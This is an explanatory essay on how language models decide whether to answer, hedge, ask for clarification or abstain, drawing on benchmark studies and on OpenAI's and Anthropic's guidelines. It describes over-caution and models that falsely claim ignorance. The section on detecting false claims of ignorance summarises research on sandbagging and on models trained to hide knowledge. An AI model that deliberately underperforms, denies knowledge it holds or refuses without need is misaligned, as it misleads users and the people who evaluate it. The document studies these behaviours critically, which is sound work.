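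When a question has a few possible meanings and the answers are short, giving every answer works. A clarifying question is better when there are many, as when someone asks what dose of a medicine to take without mentioning their age or condition. But the system should ask only if it could probably answer once it had the reply. Otherwise the asker does extra work and still gets "I don't know".

Models often fail to notice that they need to ask for clarification. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. Without a search tool, the models abstained on about 65% of questions about unknown facts and 70% of those with a false premise, but on only 28% of those that lacked necessary details. These figures count requests for clarification as abstentions, so the models must have chosen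 a meaning themselves for most of the remaining questions that lacked details. Given the missing details, they answered about 74% correctly, so asking could often have led to a right answer.

### Searching and saying what is missing

Searching makes sense when the answer exists but the model doesn't have it. In the same tests, a search tool raised the share of right answers to answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it also lowered the rate of abstention on unanswerable questions from 54.7% to 47.7%. The model may find related pages and treat them as an answer even when no page could contain one, as with the question of who will be president of the United States in 2075.

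Much of that drop came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average, though one improved slightly. The harm to abstention therefore looks modest for most of these models, which date from 2024 and 2025, while the benefit for answerable questions was large.

The increase in token use was more consistent. Xie and colleagues add up the tokens a model writes, a quarter of the tokens it reads, and 500 for each search, then divide the total by the number of correct replies. They count an abstention as correct when the question has no answer. With search, the average rose from 382 to 765 weighted tokens per correct reply. A version of OpenAI's o4-mini built for long research tasks used about 38,900.

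When Xie and colleagues let the ordinary o4-mini search up to 19 times, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven searches, while its abstention on unanswerable questions kept getting worse and the cost kept rising. A system should therefore limit how long it searches and stop early if the question has no answer. Search results can sometimes help it do so, because the models abstained more often when the pages they found stated that the answer was unknown.

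If searching fails or isn't possible, the system can still report what its evidence supports and say what is missing, so the asker knows what to look for next. The staff-handbook assistant could reply that the handbook doesn't cover parental leave and suggest asking the personnel department. For the lovastatin question, a system could say that its source mentions hyperlipidemia but doesn't specify which type.

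This only works if the system correctly identifies the problem. Some models labeled the question about Wikipedia's dragon page vague. Someone who accepted that label would try to reword the question, when they should look at the page's editing history.

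## When saying "I don't know" is evasive or dishonest

A model that calls a clear question vague has misjudged why it failed, but it hasn't necessarily hidden anything. Other non-answers give a false picture of what the answerer knows. Suppose someone asks Ben when his colleague Anna has her birthday. He could be in any of four positions:

| Case | What Ben knows | What he replies |
|---|---|---|
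| True ignorance | Nothing about the date | "I don't know." |
| Partial knowledge reported as none | It is in the second week of October | "I don't know." |
| Knowledge withheld openly | It is 9 October | "I'd rather not say." |
| Knowledge denied | It is 9 October | "I don't know." |

Ben says "I don't know" in three of the four cases, and it is false only in the last. When he knows only the week, he truly doesn't know the date, but the asker will assume he has nothing to offer, even though the week might have been enough. "I'd rather not say" gives the asker even less information about the birthday, but it leaves no false impression, and the asker can try somebody else.

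Applying these cases to a language model requires saying what it means for the model to know something. One workable test is whether it reliably gives the right answer when asked in some fair way. A model then denies knowledge if, for a reason other than doubt, it claims not to know an answer it can reliably give. For example, the company that deployed it may have told it to do so, or its training may have rewarded silence on certain topics. This definition doesn't require the model to intend to deceive, which is useful because philosophers disagree about whether models have intentions.

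### Falsehood, forthrightness and Grice's maxims

The most basic norm of honesty is that speakers should not assert what they believe is false. Forthrightness also requires them to volunteer information the listener would want, but this duty is usually weaker because privacy, tact or irrelevance can outweigh it. Ben fails to be forthright when he keeps quiet about the week, but he asserts something he believes is false only when he denies knowing the date.

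The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how a true statement can mislead. People in conversation normally assume that others are cooperating. Among other things, they expect a speaker to give as much information as the exchange needs and no more (the maxim of quantity), and to say nothing that the speaker believes false or lacks adequate evidence for (the maxim of quality). In one of Grice's examples, someone planning a holiday in France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is less specific than the traveller needs, so the traveller infers that the speaker doesn't know the town. If the speaker did know it, that inference would be wrong even though the reply was true. People draw the same kind of inference from "I don't know".

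Grice also distinguished quietly violating a maxim, which tends to mislead, from openly opting out, for example by saying "my lips are sealed". By this distinction, hiding partial knowledge is a quiet violation, while saying "I'd rather not say" is opting out.

The two maxims conflict when the answerer is unsure. In the earlier legal example, the system was 60% confident in its best answer, "one year". The maxim of quantity favours giving that answer, but the maxim of quality counts against asserting it on such weak evidence. "Probably one year, but I'm only 60% sure" largely satisfies both, because it asserts only a likelihood. The conflict is therefore sharpest when a system has to choose between a flat answer and none. Hedging can also break the maxim of quantity, because a caveat on every sentence gives the asker more than they need and hides the caveats that matter.

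A high threshold for answering can also make "I don't know" close to a false statement. If the error penalty is 99 points, the threshold is 99%, and the system will decline to give an answer it is 97% confident in. Few people would claim to know a date at 60% confidence, but most would at 97%. The system could accurately say "I'm not certain enough to answer" instead.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. In the version of October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranks the possible outcomes when a model is uncertain, from best to worst:

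1. Confident right answer
2. Hedged right answer
3. No answer
4. Hedged wrong answer
5. Confident wrong answer

A model can't choose to be right, so this order doesn't settle when it should abstain. That depends on how far apart the outcomes are. Let a confident right answer earn 1 point, a hedged right answer h, and no answer 0. Let a hedged wrong answer cost m points and a confident wrong one L. If p is the probability of being right, a hedged answer beats silence when

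p > m/(h + m),

and a confident answer beats a hedged one when

p > (L − m)/((1 − h) + (L − m)).

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 if stated plainly and 0.8 if hedged (h), a wrong answer loses 2 if stated plainly (L) and 0.2 if hedged (m), and silence scores 0. The model should then stay silent when its chance of being right is below 20%, hedge between 20% and 90%, and answer plainly above that. If people often overlook hedges, a hedged mistake does more harm, and raising m to 1.2 to reflect this narrows the range for hedging to between 60% and 80%. Both sets of numbers fit OpenAI's ranking, so a model that starts answering at 20% and one that stays silent until 60% would both be consistent with it.

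OpenAI's more specific advice is to use "I don't know" or "I'm not sure" when the model has no leading guess, and "I think" or "It might be" when it has a guess with a decent chance of being wrong. Suppose a system is 60% confident in an answer but says "I don't know" because its threshold for answering is 75%. By OpenAI's standard, that wording is wrong because it reports partial knowledge as none.

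Under the same guidance, models should avoid percentages unless a user or developer asks for them. This makes conversation more natural, but it would not serve the two people in the legal example well. They can't tell from "I think it's one year" whether the system's confidence is 60% or 85%, and the cautious asker needs 90%.

Several of OpenAI's examples treat over-caution as a fault. Two of them concern MD5 hashes, strings of characters that a program computes from text. The hash of "hello" appears all over the web, so the model should simply state it, and adding "If I remember correctly" is a minor fault. The model hasn't memorized the hash of "gremlin", so it should say it isn't sure and suggest a dedicated tool. When a user sends a blurry photo of a pill bottle, the model should say it can't make out the label and ask for the medicine's name. OpenAI rejects both "I can't answer that"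 and a guess that the pills are ibuprofen.

Another example is a hard competition problem in mathematics. OpenAI treats describing failed attempts and offering to continue as a minor fault, but it treats "This question is too hard for me" as a violation, like a confident wrong solution. That reply might be true, but OpenAI lists it under its rules on following instructions, which suggests that it objects to the lack of effort.

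### When OpenAI permits feigned ignorance

By default, OpenAI forbids its models to lie, either by making intentionally untrue statements or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. A developer can override this rule with an explicit instruction. In one example, a developer has built a product on GPT-4 and tells the model to say it doesn't know when users ask what it is built on. OpenAI marks the reply "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred" as compliant, even though the model has the answer. OpenAI also warns developers that using outputs to mislead people may violate its usage policies.

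The Spec has a second ranking for questions that touch on protected information, such as instructions that a developer has explicitly marked as confidential. A good answer comes first, followed by a refusal, a lie of omission, a lie of commission and, last, revealing the information. Pretending not to know is therefore worse than openly refusing but better than leaking the information. OpenAI's reason is that a refusal can itself reveal something, since someone could guess at a hidden text one word at a time and treat each refusal as confirmation. OpenAI expects this to be extremely unlikely in normal use.

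The distinction between the two kinds of lie isn't always convincing. If a user tries to get a model to confirm that certain chemicals can make a weapon, OpenAI approves the reply "I'm not aware of any such applications" and calls it a lie of omission. But if the model recognizes the application, the reply is a false statement about what it knows and should be classed as a denial of knowledge.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address, and the new version is organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. An August version had already added a section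 on the model's capabilities and limits, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026).

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes an example from the new text. A user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, and the airline says it makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. The model must not invent a death in the family. It has to admit it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

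In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator thezvi compared the old and new versions of the Model Spec and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Both describe how OpenAI wants its models to behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't fully reflect the revised text.

### Anthropic's constitution

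Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. thezvi contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. The two companies ask for much the same thing on uncertainty. Anthropic wants Claude to be calibrated, be open about how confident it is, and share relevant information by default.

Anthropic is stricter about vagueness. It asks Claude to be "diplomatically honest, but not dishonestly diplomatic". Claude may choose what to emphasize and put things kindly, but it should generally avoid being deliberately vague. Anthropic adds that openly declining to answer need not be vague. If asked for its opinion on a divisive political issue, Claude may decline to give it while acknowledging that it has one, which is the same as Ben's "I'd rather not say". Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state it plainly even if some people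 won't like it.

The companies differ most on the case of Fred. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to reveal which model a product runs on, but not to deny being Claude. OpenAI's 2025 text lets the model claim to be unsure. OpenAI staff also seem more comfortable with some deliberate vagueness. A speaker on OpenAI's podcast described a child asking ChatGPT whether Santa Claus is real. The model gave a slightly vague answer, which the speaker said complied with the Spec because the person asking might be a child. Many parents would agree, though the reason for the vagueness was the child's age rather than uncertainty about the answer.

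Anthropic and OpenAI both treat over-caution as a real problem. Anthropic lists needless caveats and refusals based on unlikely harms among its familiar forms, and wants Claude to tell people what it can't help with, even if it doesn't say why, so that they can look elsewhere. OpenAI calls refusing to discuss a polarizing topic "itself a form of agenda". It rejects "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope" as a reply to a question about Tiananmen Square. If the model can answer the question well, this reply is misleading, because someone who believes it will think the model is unable to answer when it is actually avoiding the subject.

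### Dishonest or merely unhelpful

Someone could argue that a system that habitually gives safe non-answers is unhelpful but not dishonest. It asserts nothing false about the world, and TruthfulQA counts "No comment" as truthful for this reason. Dishonesty also seems to require an attempt to mislead, whereas a system with a high confidence threshold for answering is just following a cautious rule. On this view, the threshold is badly chosen and should be lowered, but the system isn't lying.

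The opposing argument is that people who read "I don't know" conclude that the system has no useful answer. If it often has one, many of them will be misled, whatever the system intends. Its designers can foresee this and choose the wording or training that leads to it, so they may be dishonest even if it makes no sense to call the model dishonest. A false "I don't know" is also harder for the asker to notice than a useless answer, because it looks exactly like a true one.

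One way to separate these arguments is to ask whether rewording the reply would fix the fault without revealing the answer. Suppose the system in the legal example replied, "I have a likely answer, but I'm not confident enough to give it." That reply would not mislead anyone about whether the system had an answer, so any remaining complaint would be about usefulness.

It is dishonest for a system to describe a choice to withhold an answer as a lack of knowledge, but a high threshold alone is not dishonest. Whether the description is dishonest also depends on what the asker understands. If an operator tells everyone that "I don't know" means "less than 75% sure", the phrase won't mislead anyone who has read the notice. Ordinary chatbots come with no such notice, so their users will give the words their everyday meaning.

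This confusion makes it harder for users to get useful guesses. Suppose a system says "I don't know" 100 times. In 70 cases it has no idea, and in the other 30 it is withholding an answer with a 60% chance of being right. A user who could tell the two apart would ask for a best guess 30 times and get about 18 right answers. Without that information, they would have to ask all 100 times to get the same 18, along with 70 worthless guesses they couldn't tell from the rest, and most people would probably give up.

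"Insufficient information" can do more harm than "I don't know" because it appears to describe the evidence rather than the system. A person who asks whether two medicines interact might take it to mean that nobody has found an interaction. If the system had rated an interaction as likely but withheld that estimate out of caution, the answer would have made the person less safe.

### Detecting false claims of ignorance

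The simplest check is to ask for the same fact in another form. If a model says it doesn't know when someone was born, a tester can ask how old that person was at an event with a known date, or offer four birth dates to choose from. Random guessing would pick the right date about 25 times in 100. If the model gets 60 in 100 right on questions it had said it couldn't answer, it must have had some relevant knowledge.

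A model that says "I don't know" but answers correctly when asked another way isn't necessarily being dishonest. A system that answers only when it is at least 75% confident should abstain at 60%, and some answers are easier to recognize than to recall. A model may also be able to recall a fact in only one direction. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent's name, could name the celebrity only 33% of the time.

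A score below chance is much harder to explain innocently. Clinical psychologists use such scores to detect feigned memory loss. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half of a set of two-option questions right by guessing, while someone who is pretending may avoid the right answers and score lower. On 100 such questions, a pure guesser would get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time. The method detects only people who avoid the right answers too consistently, so a careful pretender could escape detection by answering at random.

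A tester can also reward the model for answering. With no penalty for mistakes, even a very unsure system should give its best guess. Suppose a system abstained on some questions when a wrong answer lost 1 point, which implies a threshold of 50%, and then got 90% of them right once the penalty was removed. The threshold can't explain those abstentions, so the system was either badly underconfident or withholding answers for some other reason. But the experiments by Moon and by Wang and colleagues showed that models hardly respond to penalties stated in a prompt, so a model that keeps saying "I don't know" when offered points for answering may just not be responding to the incentive.

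Training can reveal abilities that a model hides in its replies. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues had one team prepare five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably. Tests that relied only on the models' replies failed when a model convincingly imitated a weaker one. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task consistently brought out the underperforming models' full ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its ability.

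The third approach is to compare the reply with signals inside the model. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal activity to recognize deceptive replies. It caught 95% to 99% of them when set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations. The study tested other kinds of deception, such as a simulated trader concealing an illegal trade, so these figures may not apply to "I don't know".

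In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge but deny having it when asked directly. One group of models gave replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. Writing the first words of a reply and letting the model continue was among the most effective ways to get the models to reveal what they knew.

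This evidence is thin for judging everyday chatbots because the experimenters trained or prompted their models to conceal things. The results help show whether testers can find concealment, but they are little help in estimating how often it happens. Internal signals are also ambiguous. Gekhman and colleagues estimated in *Inside-Out* (2025) that three open models held on average 40% more factual knowledge internally than they expressed. Sometimes a model ranked the right answer above every alternative yet never produced it in 1,000 attempts. If such a model said "I don't know", it could be accurately reporting what it is able to say, even though the answer is stored inside it.

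Evidence of evasion is stronger when a model declines more often after a change that has no bearing on the answer. For example, Claude 3 Opus declined more of the same questions when it was shown certain user biographies.

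## How test scoring rewards guessing, and how it can reward abstention

OpenAI's guidelines rank giving no answer above giving a wrong one, and Anthropic asks its models to be open about their uncertainty. Yet most of the tests that companies use to compare models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. A model therefore does best if it always guesses, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring version will tend to keep the one that guesses.

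### Why guessing beats abstaining

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. A system has n candidate answers to a question, and pᵢ is the probability that answer i is right.

1. If the system abstains, it scores 0 for certain.
2. If it gives answer i, it scores 1 with probability pᵢ and 0 otherwise, so its expected score is pᵢ. A probability can't be negative, so guessing is never worse than abstaining.
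3. If at least one of the n answers must be right, the probabilities add up to at least 1, and the likeliest answer has a probability of at least 1/n. Its expected score is therefore above 0, which makes guessing strictly better.

Kalai and colleagues prove in their 2025 preprint that right-or-wrong grading never favors abstaining over guessing, whatever beliefs the system may hold, and they call the proof trivial. The system doesn't need good probabilities for the argument to work, because a guess scores at least as much as an abstention whatever the right answer turns out to be. Right-or-wrong grading is the threshold rule with an error penalty of 0.

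A random guess at someone's birthday has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right, but guessing can add points over a long test. Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses on those 40, gets four right and scores 64, with no penalty for its 36 wrong answers.

Bluffing scores even better when the grader makes mistakes. Many tests use a language model to decide whether an answer matches the official one, and Kalai and colleagues point out that such graders sometimes mark wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics. That kind of mistake can earn points for a bluff but not for an abstention.

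### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

When Kalai and colleagues announced their preprint on OpenAI's website in September 2025, they illustrated the problem with two of the company's models, both tested on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| o4-mini (the older model) | 24% | 75% | 1% |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-thinking-mini, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. If each wrong answer loses L points, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26L and o4-mini scores 24 − 75L. The scores are equal when L is about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 4%. Therefore, o4-mini is the better choice only for someone willing to act on an answer that is 96% likely to be wrong.

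The two models may also differ in what they know, so the table can't show how much accuracy GPT-5-thinking-mini lost by abstaining. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an expanded version of the work that Kalai, Nachum and colleagues published in *Nature* in April 2026, reports an experiment that better isolates the effect of abstaining. They ran SimpleQA again with GPT-5-mini and o4-mini, first with the plain questions and then with an instruction never to abstain. On the plain questions, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When told never to abstain, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2%.

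GPT-5-mini's extra guesses added 5.8 percentage points of right answers and 55.9 points of wrong ones, so about 9% of them were right. It had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong. But it could have declined more, because its wrong answers outnumbered its right ones on the plain questions. With a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, it would have scored below a model that never answered.

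Models often face questions they can't answer, partly because many facts are rare. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. It can learn a fact that follows no pattern, such as a birthday, only if that fact appears in its training data. The share of such facts that appear exactly once in the data is an estimate of how much the model has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model will produce falsehoods about such facts at a rate at least roughly equal to this share, even if the training data contain no errors. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Capital cities appear many times, so models rarely get them wrong. This minimum error rate applies only to the pretrained model, because later training can teach it to abstain. Santosh Vempala,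 a co-author, said in a 2025 talk on the results that later training could in principle eliminate such errors.

### How common benchmarks score "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four influential leaderboards to find out how common right-or-wrong grading is. The benchmarks included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), repairs to real software (SWE-bench) and very difficult expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten gave no credit for abstaining.

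The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. But a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, while a fair reply with some factual errors gets 5 or 6, so "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

Kalai and colleagues examined only ten of the hundreds of benchmarks in use, and they looked at the leaderboards in June 2025. They also found exceptions outside the headline rankings. In one test of social bias, for example, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the right answer to who planted the bomb is that nobody can tell. But developers advertise the headline rankings, and Google and OpenAI include the same benchmarks in their reports.

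Humanity's Last Exam also publishes a calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues explain why this doesn't solve the problem. A model that states 0% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if all its answers are wrong, and the largest possible error if they are all right.

The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues argues against adding special hallucination tests while leaving the main benchmarks unchanged. It compares hallucination to an earlier habit of some chatbots, which began too many replies with "Certainly". A single test could end that habit, because dropping the word doesn't lower a model's score on any other test. But abstaining lowers the score on nearly every right-or-wrong test, so a model that abstains more to do well on one hallucination test does worse on most others.

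That argument about incentives doesn't establish how much of models' guessing is due to the benchmarks. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer half of the SimpleQA questions even though nearly all the prominent benchmarks rewarded guessing at the time, so developers can evidently accept a lower score when they want a more cautious model.

### Open rubrics

Penalties for errors are an old idea. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty and that the main benchmarks should adopt such questions. They call a question "open rubric" if it makes clear to the test-taker how the grader will score errors and abstentions, and "closed rubric" if it doesn't.

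The preprint expressed the rule as a penalty for mistakes. The *Nature* version mostly uses an equivalent reward for abstaining, where a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores t and a mistake scores 0. Kalai and colleagues prefer the reward because it is easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% of the credit, a guess is worth making only when it is more than 75% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues want the scoring rule stated in the question because the harm of a mistake depends on the situation. A made-up meaning for an acronym does little damage, but a made-up capacity limit for a lift could kill someone, and overstating the limit is worse than understating it. A benchmark with a hidden penalty favours models whose usual caution happens to suit that penalty. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in theory do well at every setting by guessing when there is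 no penalty and answering more selectively as the penalty rises. The preprint calls this "behavioral calibration". A tester can check it by comparing right and wrong answers across confidence thresholds, without asking the model for a probability.

When wrong answers carry no penalty, the instruction is to make a best guess, as in an ordinary exam. This keeps a model that usually abstains from losing points on accuracy for abstaining, as GPT-5-mini's result illustrates.

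### The experiment with four models

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change which version of a model a developer prefers. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and four leading models of the time: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They compared each model's ordinary answers with its answers after a consistency check, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether the two answers agree. If they agree, the system gives the first answer. Otherwise it says "I don't know".

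The table gives average scores without the check and then with it. In the columns with a penalty, a wrong answer costs 1 point.

| Model | Rubric not stated, no penalty | Rubric not stated, penalty 1 | Rubric stated, no penalty | Rubric stated, penalty 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
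| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column is ordinary accuracy, and the check lowered it for every model. Subtracting the second column from the first gives the share of wrong answers. For Gemini 3 Pro, the check cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions, but it also cut right answers by 10 percentage points. Most users would welcome that trade, but a developer who ranked versions by accuracy would reject the check. When the question stated the rubric, the check raised every model's score, with or without a penalty.

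The check improved every score even when the penalty of 1 was hidden, so the penalty alone is enough to make abstention worthwhile. Stating the rubric matters most when there is no penalty. In that case, the instructions told the model never to abstain, so the system asked it to choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in the no-penalty column therefore come from having a second attempt. They support the narrower claim that a developer can adopt an abstention method without losing accuracy, provided that the system can switch the method off when the question calls for a guess.

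Stating the penalty also helped the models without any check. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. An instruction to guess raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46, because it had declined to answer about a third of the plain questions.

With one exception, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they did not adjust nearly enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by saying "I don't know" to every question.

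Other researchers found that models responded less to changes in the scoring rule. Wang and colleagues' models answered almost everything, even at a penalty of 100. Their decisions agreed well with their stated confidence at penalties up to 5, then abruptly stopped agreeing at higher ones. The early agreement probably means little, because the models stated such high confidence that answering was the right choice at low penalties anyway. Moon tested small open models on questions from SimpleQA Verified. Like the four models in *Nature*, they scored lower at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining, but none of them abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%.

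Large models seem to respond to a stated penalty on some questions, though too weakly, and small ones hardly respond at all. The *Nature* experiment measured only which version of a model would rank higher on a scoreboard. It didn't include training a model to do well on open rubrics, so it can't show whether models would hallucinate less if benchmarks adopted those rubrics.

### Announcing payoffs in the prompt

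A developer who can't retrain a model can still put the scoring rule in its instructions. Zong and colleagues do this in their I-CALM prompt, which gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". They also ask for a confidence figure with each answer and include principles such as truthfulness and humility. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering scores better on average than abstaining when p − (1 − p) is more than 0.4, which means p is above 70%.

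When the model abstained, it also had to give its best guess, so Zong and colleagues could count how many of the withheld answers would have been wrong. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on the 14,267 questions of PopQA as they added parts of the prompt one at a time.

| Prompt | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors withheld | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points for right and wrong answers only | 84.8% | 48.6% | 24.8% | 96.4% |
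| With 0.4 points for abstaining | 68.9% | 41.8% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| With the principles as well (I-CALM) | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% |

With each addition, the model withheld more of its errors, and it avoided more wrong answers than it lost right ones. Telling GPT-5 mini to say "I don't know" when uncertain was a cruder method that reduced coverage to 29%. The same instruction reduced coverage to 0.2% for Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

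Under I-CALM's own scoring rule, however, both models did worse with the full prompt than a model that always said "I don't know", which would have scored 0.40 points per question. GPT-5 mini scored 0.34, up from 0.24 without the principles, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score works out at about 0.37.

The size of the payoffs had little effect on GPT-5 mini either. Zong and colleagues varied the reward for abstaining from 0.2 to 0.8, which should have raised the confidence threshold for answering from 60% to 90%. Without the principles, coverage fell only from 68.8% to 64.8%. When they offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, the model should never have answered, but its results imply that it still answered roughly two questions in five. It seems to have treated the reward as a sign that abstaining was acceptable, without using its size to calculate when to answer. Moon similarly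 suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining matters more than how much.

Zong and colleagues then tried the prompt on five models and three sets of questions. They judged each combination by the share of errors withheld minus the share of right answers withheld. The full prompt gave the best result in 14 of the 15 combinations, but the gains varied a great deal:

- Announcing a reward for abstaining did nothing for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on PopQA, where selective risk moved from 38.8% to 39.5%. Adding the principles brought it down to 32.2%.
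- On easier trivia questions, where models made few errors to begin with, GPT-4o mini's selective risk was slightly higher with the full prompt (15.6%) than with no instructions (14.8%).
- On SimpleQA Verified, the principles made GPT-4o mini withhold a third of its right answers, twice as many as before, and its overall result got worse. This was the one exception among the 15.
- On the same questions, GPT-5 mini was wrong in 87% of its answers both with no instructions and with the full prompt.

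A prompt like this can therefore make a model more selective, but developers can't rely on it to hold a model to a particular threshold. They would have to test it on each model and each kind of question.

### Negative marking in human exams

Exams for people have penalized wrong answers for decades. Kalai and colleagues list several Indian entrance exams (including JEE, NEET and GATE), the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE. These exams state their scoring in advance, as open rubrics do, but their penalties are much milder than those proposed for language models. The table scales the scoring of three of these exams so that a right answer earns 1 and a blank earns 0.

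| Exam | Options per question | Cost of a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Average gain from a blind guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEET (medical schools in India) | 4 | 0.25 | 20% | +0.06 |
| SAT before 2016 | 5 | 0.25 | 20% | 0 |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 5 | 0.33 | 25% | −0.07 |

NEET deducts a quarter of a right answer's marks for a wrong answer, but a blind guess among four options still gains a little on average. The old SAT used the same penalty with five options, so blind guessing neither gained nor lost marks on average. The AMC gives 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. It rewards abstention as the *Nature* proposal does, and a blind guess scores less on average than a blank. In all three exams, a student who can rule out two options scores more on average by answering.

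Penalties for wrong answers reduce guessing more for some people than for others. In *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* (2014), the economist Katherine Baldiga gave people practice questions from SAT history tests. Without a penalty, everyone answered every question. When there was a small penalty and Baldiga presented the task as an SAT, women skipped more questions than men who knew the material equally well. People who skipped questions also scored worse than others with the same knowledge. She and David Klinowski later found that the gap between men and women in skipped questions shrank after Chile removed the penalty from its university entrance exam.

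A cautious student can miss out on many points by not guessing. Suppose two students can each narrow 20 old SAT questions down to two options. Guessing gains 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375 points per question on average. The student who answers all 20 gains an average of 7.5 points, and the one who skips them gains nothing, although both know the same amount. This is a serious fault in an admissions exam, because the score is supposed to measure knowledge rather than willingness to guess.

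The same effect occurs with language models, since a penalised score depends on both what a model knows and how willing it is to answer. This is less unfair for models, because users need to know how a model behaves when it is unsure, and a developer can change that behaviour. But it still makes a single score hard to interpret. Asking every question twice, once with an instruction to guess and once with a stated penalty, would separate knowledge from willingness to answer, as the results for GPT-5-mini do.

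### Objections to open rubrics

People who ask chatbots questions rarely state a penalty for wrong answers. Someone who wants to know whether two medicines interact won't add that a mistake is nine times as bad as a right answer is good. A model could therefore follow stated rubrics perfectly and still be too bold or too timid in ordinary use. Kalai and colleagues concede that closed rubrics are closer to real conditions in this respect. They add that a test could leave the penalty unstated and set it to suit each question, which would measure whether a model can judge how serious a mistake would be. But the testers would first have to agree on how harmful each mistake is. Open rubrics suit companies better than individual users, because a company that builds a product on a model can write the penalty into the model's standing instructions.

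Models might also learn to abstain only when a rubric tells them to. An open-rubric score doesn't measure how a model behaves without a rubric, so a developer could train for the test without reducing guessing elsewhere. Kalai and colleagues respond by comparing models to students, who know when they are taking an exam and guess more in exams than in daily life. They argue that models now treat every question as an exam, and that a stated rubric would let models tell exams from other situations.

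This reply assumes that the lesson carries over to ordinary questions, and the little available evidence gives reason to doubt that. Moon trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, to decide whether to answer according to a stated threshold. The model did not consistently follow thresholds it had not been trained on, and it stopped abstaining when Moon added a single line to the prompt. Another version, trained on four thresholds instead of two, answered less often as the threshold rose, but its decisions still often disagreed with the rule it had been trained on. Larger models may generalise better, but until someone has tested that, a benchmark would also need some questions without a rubric.

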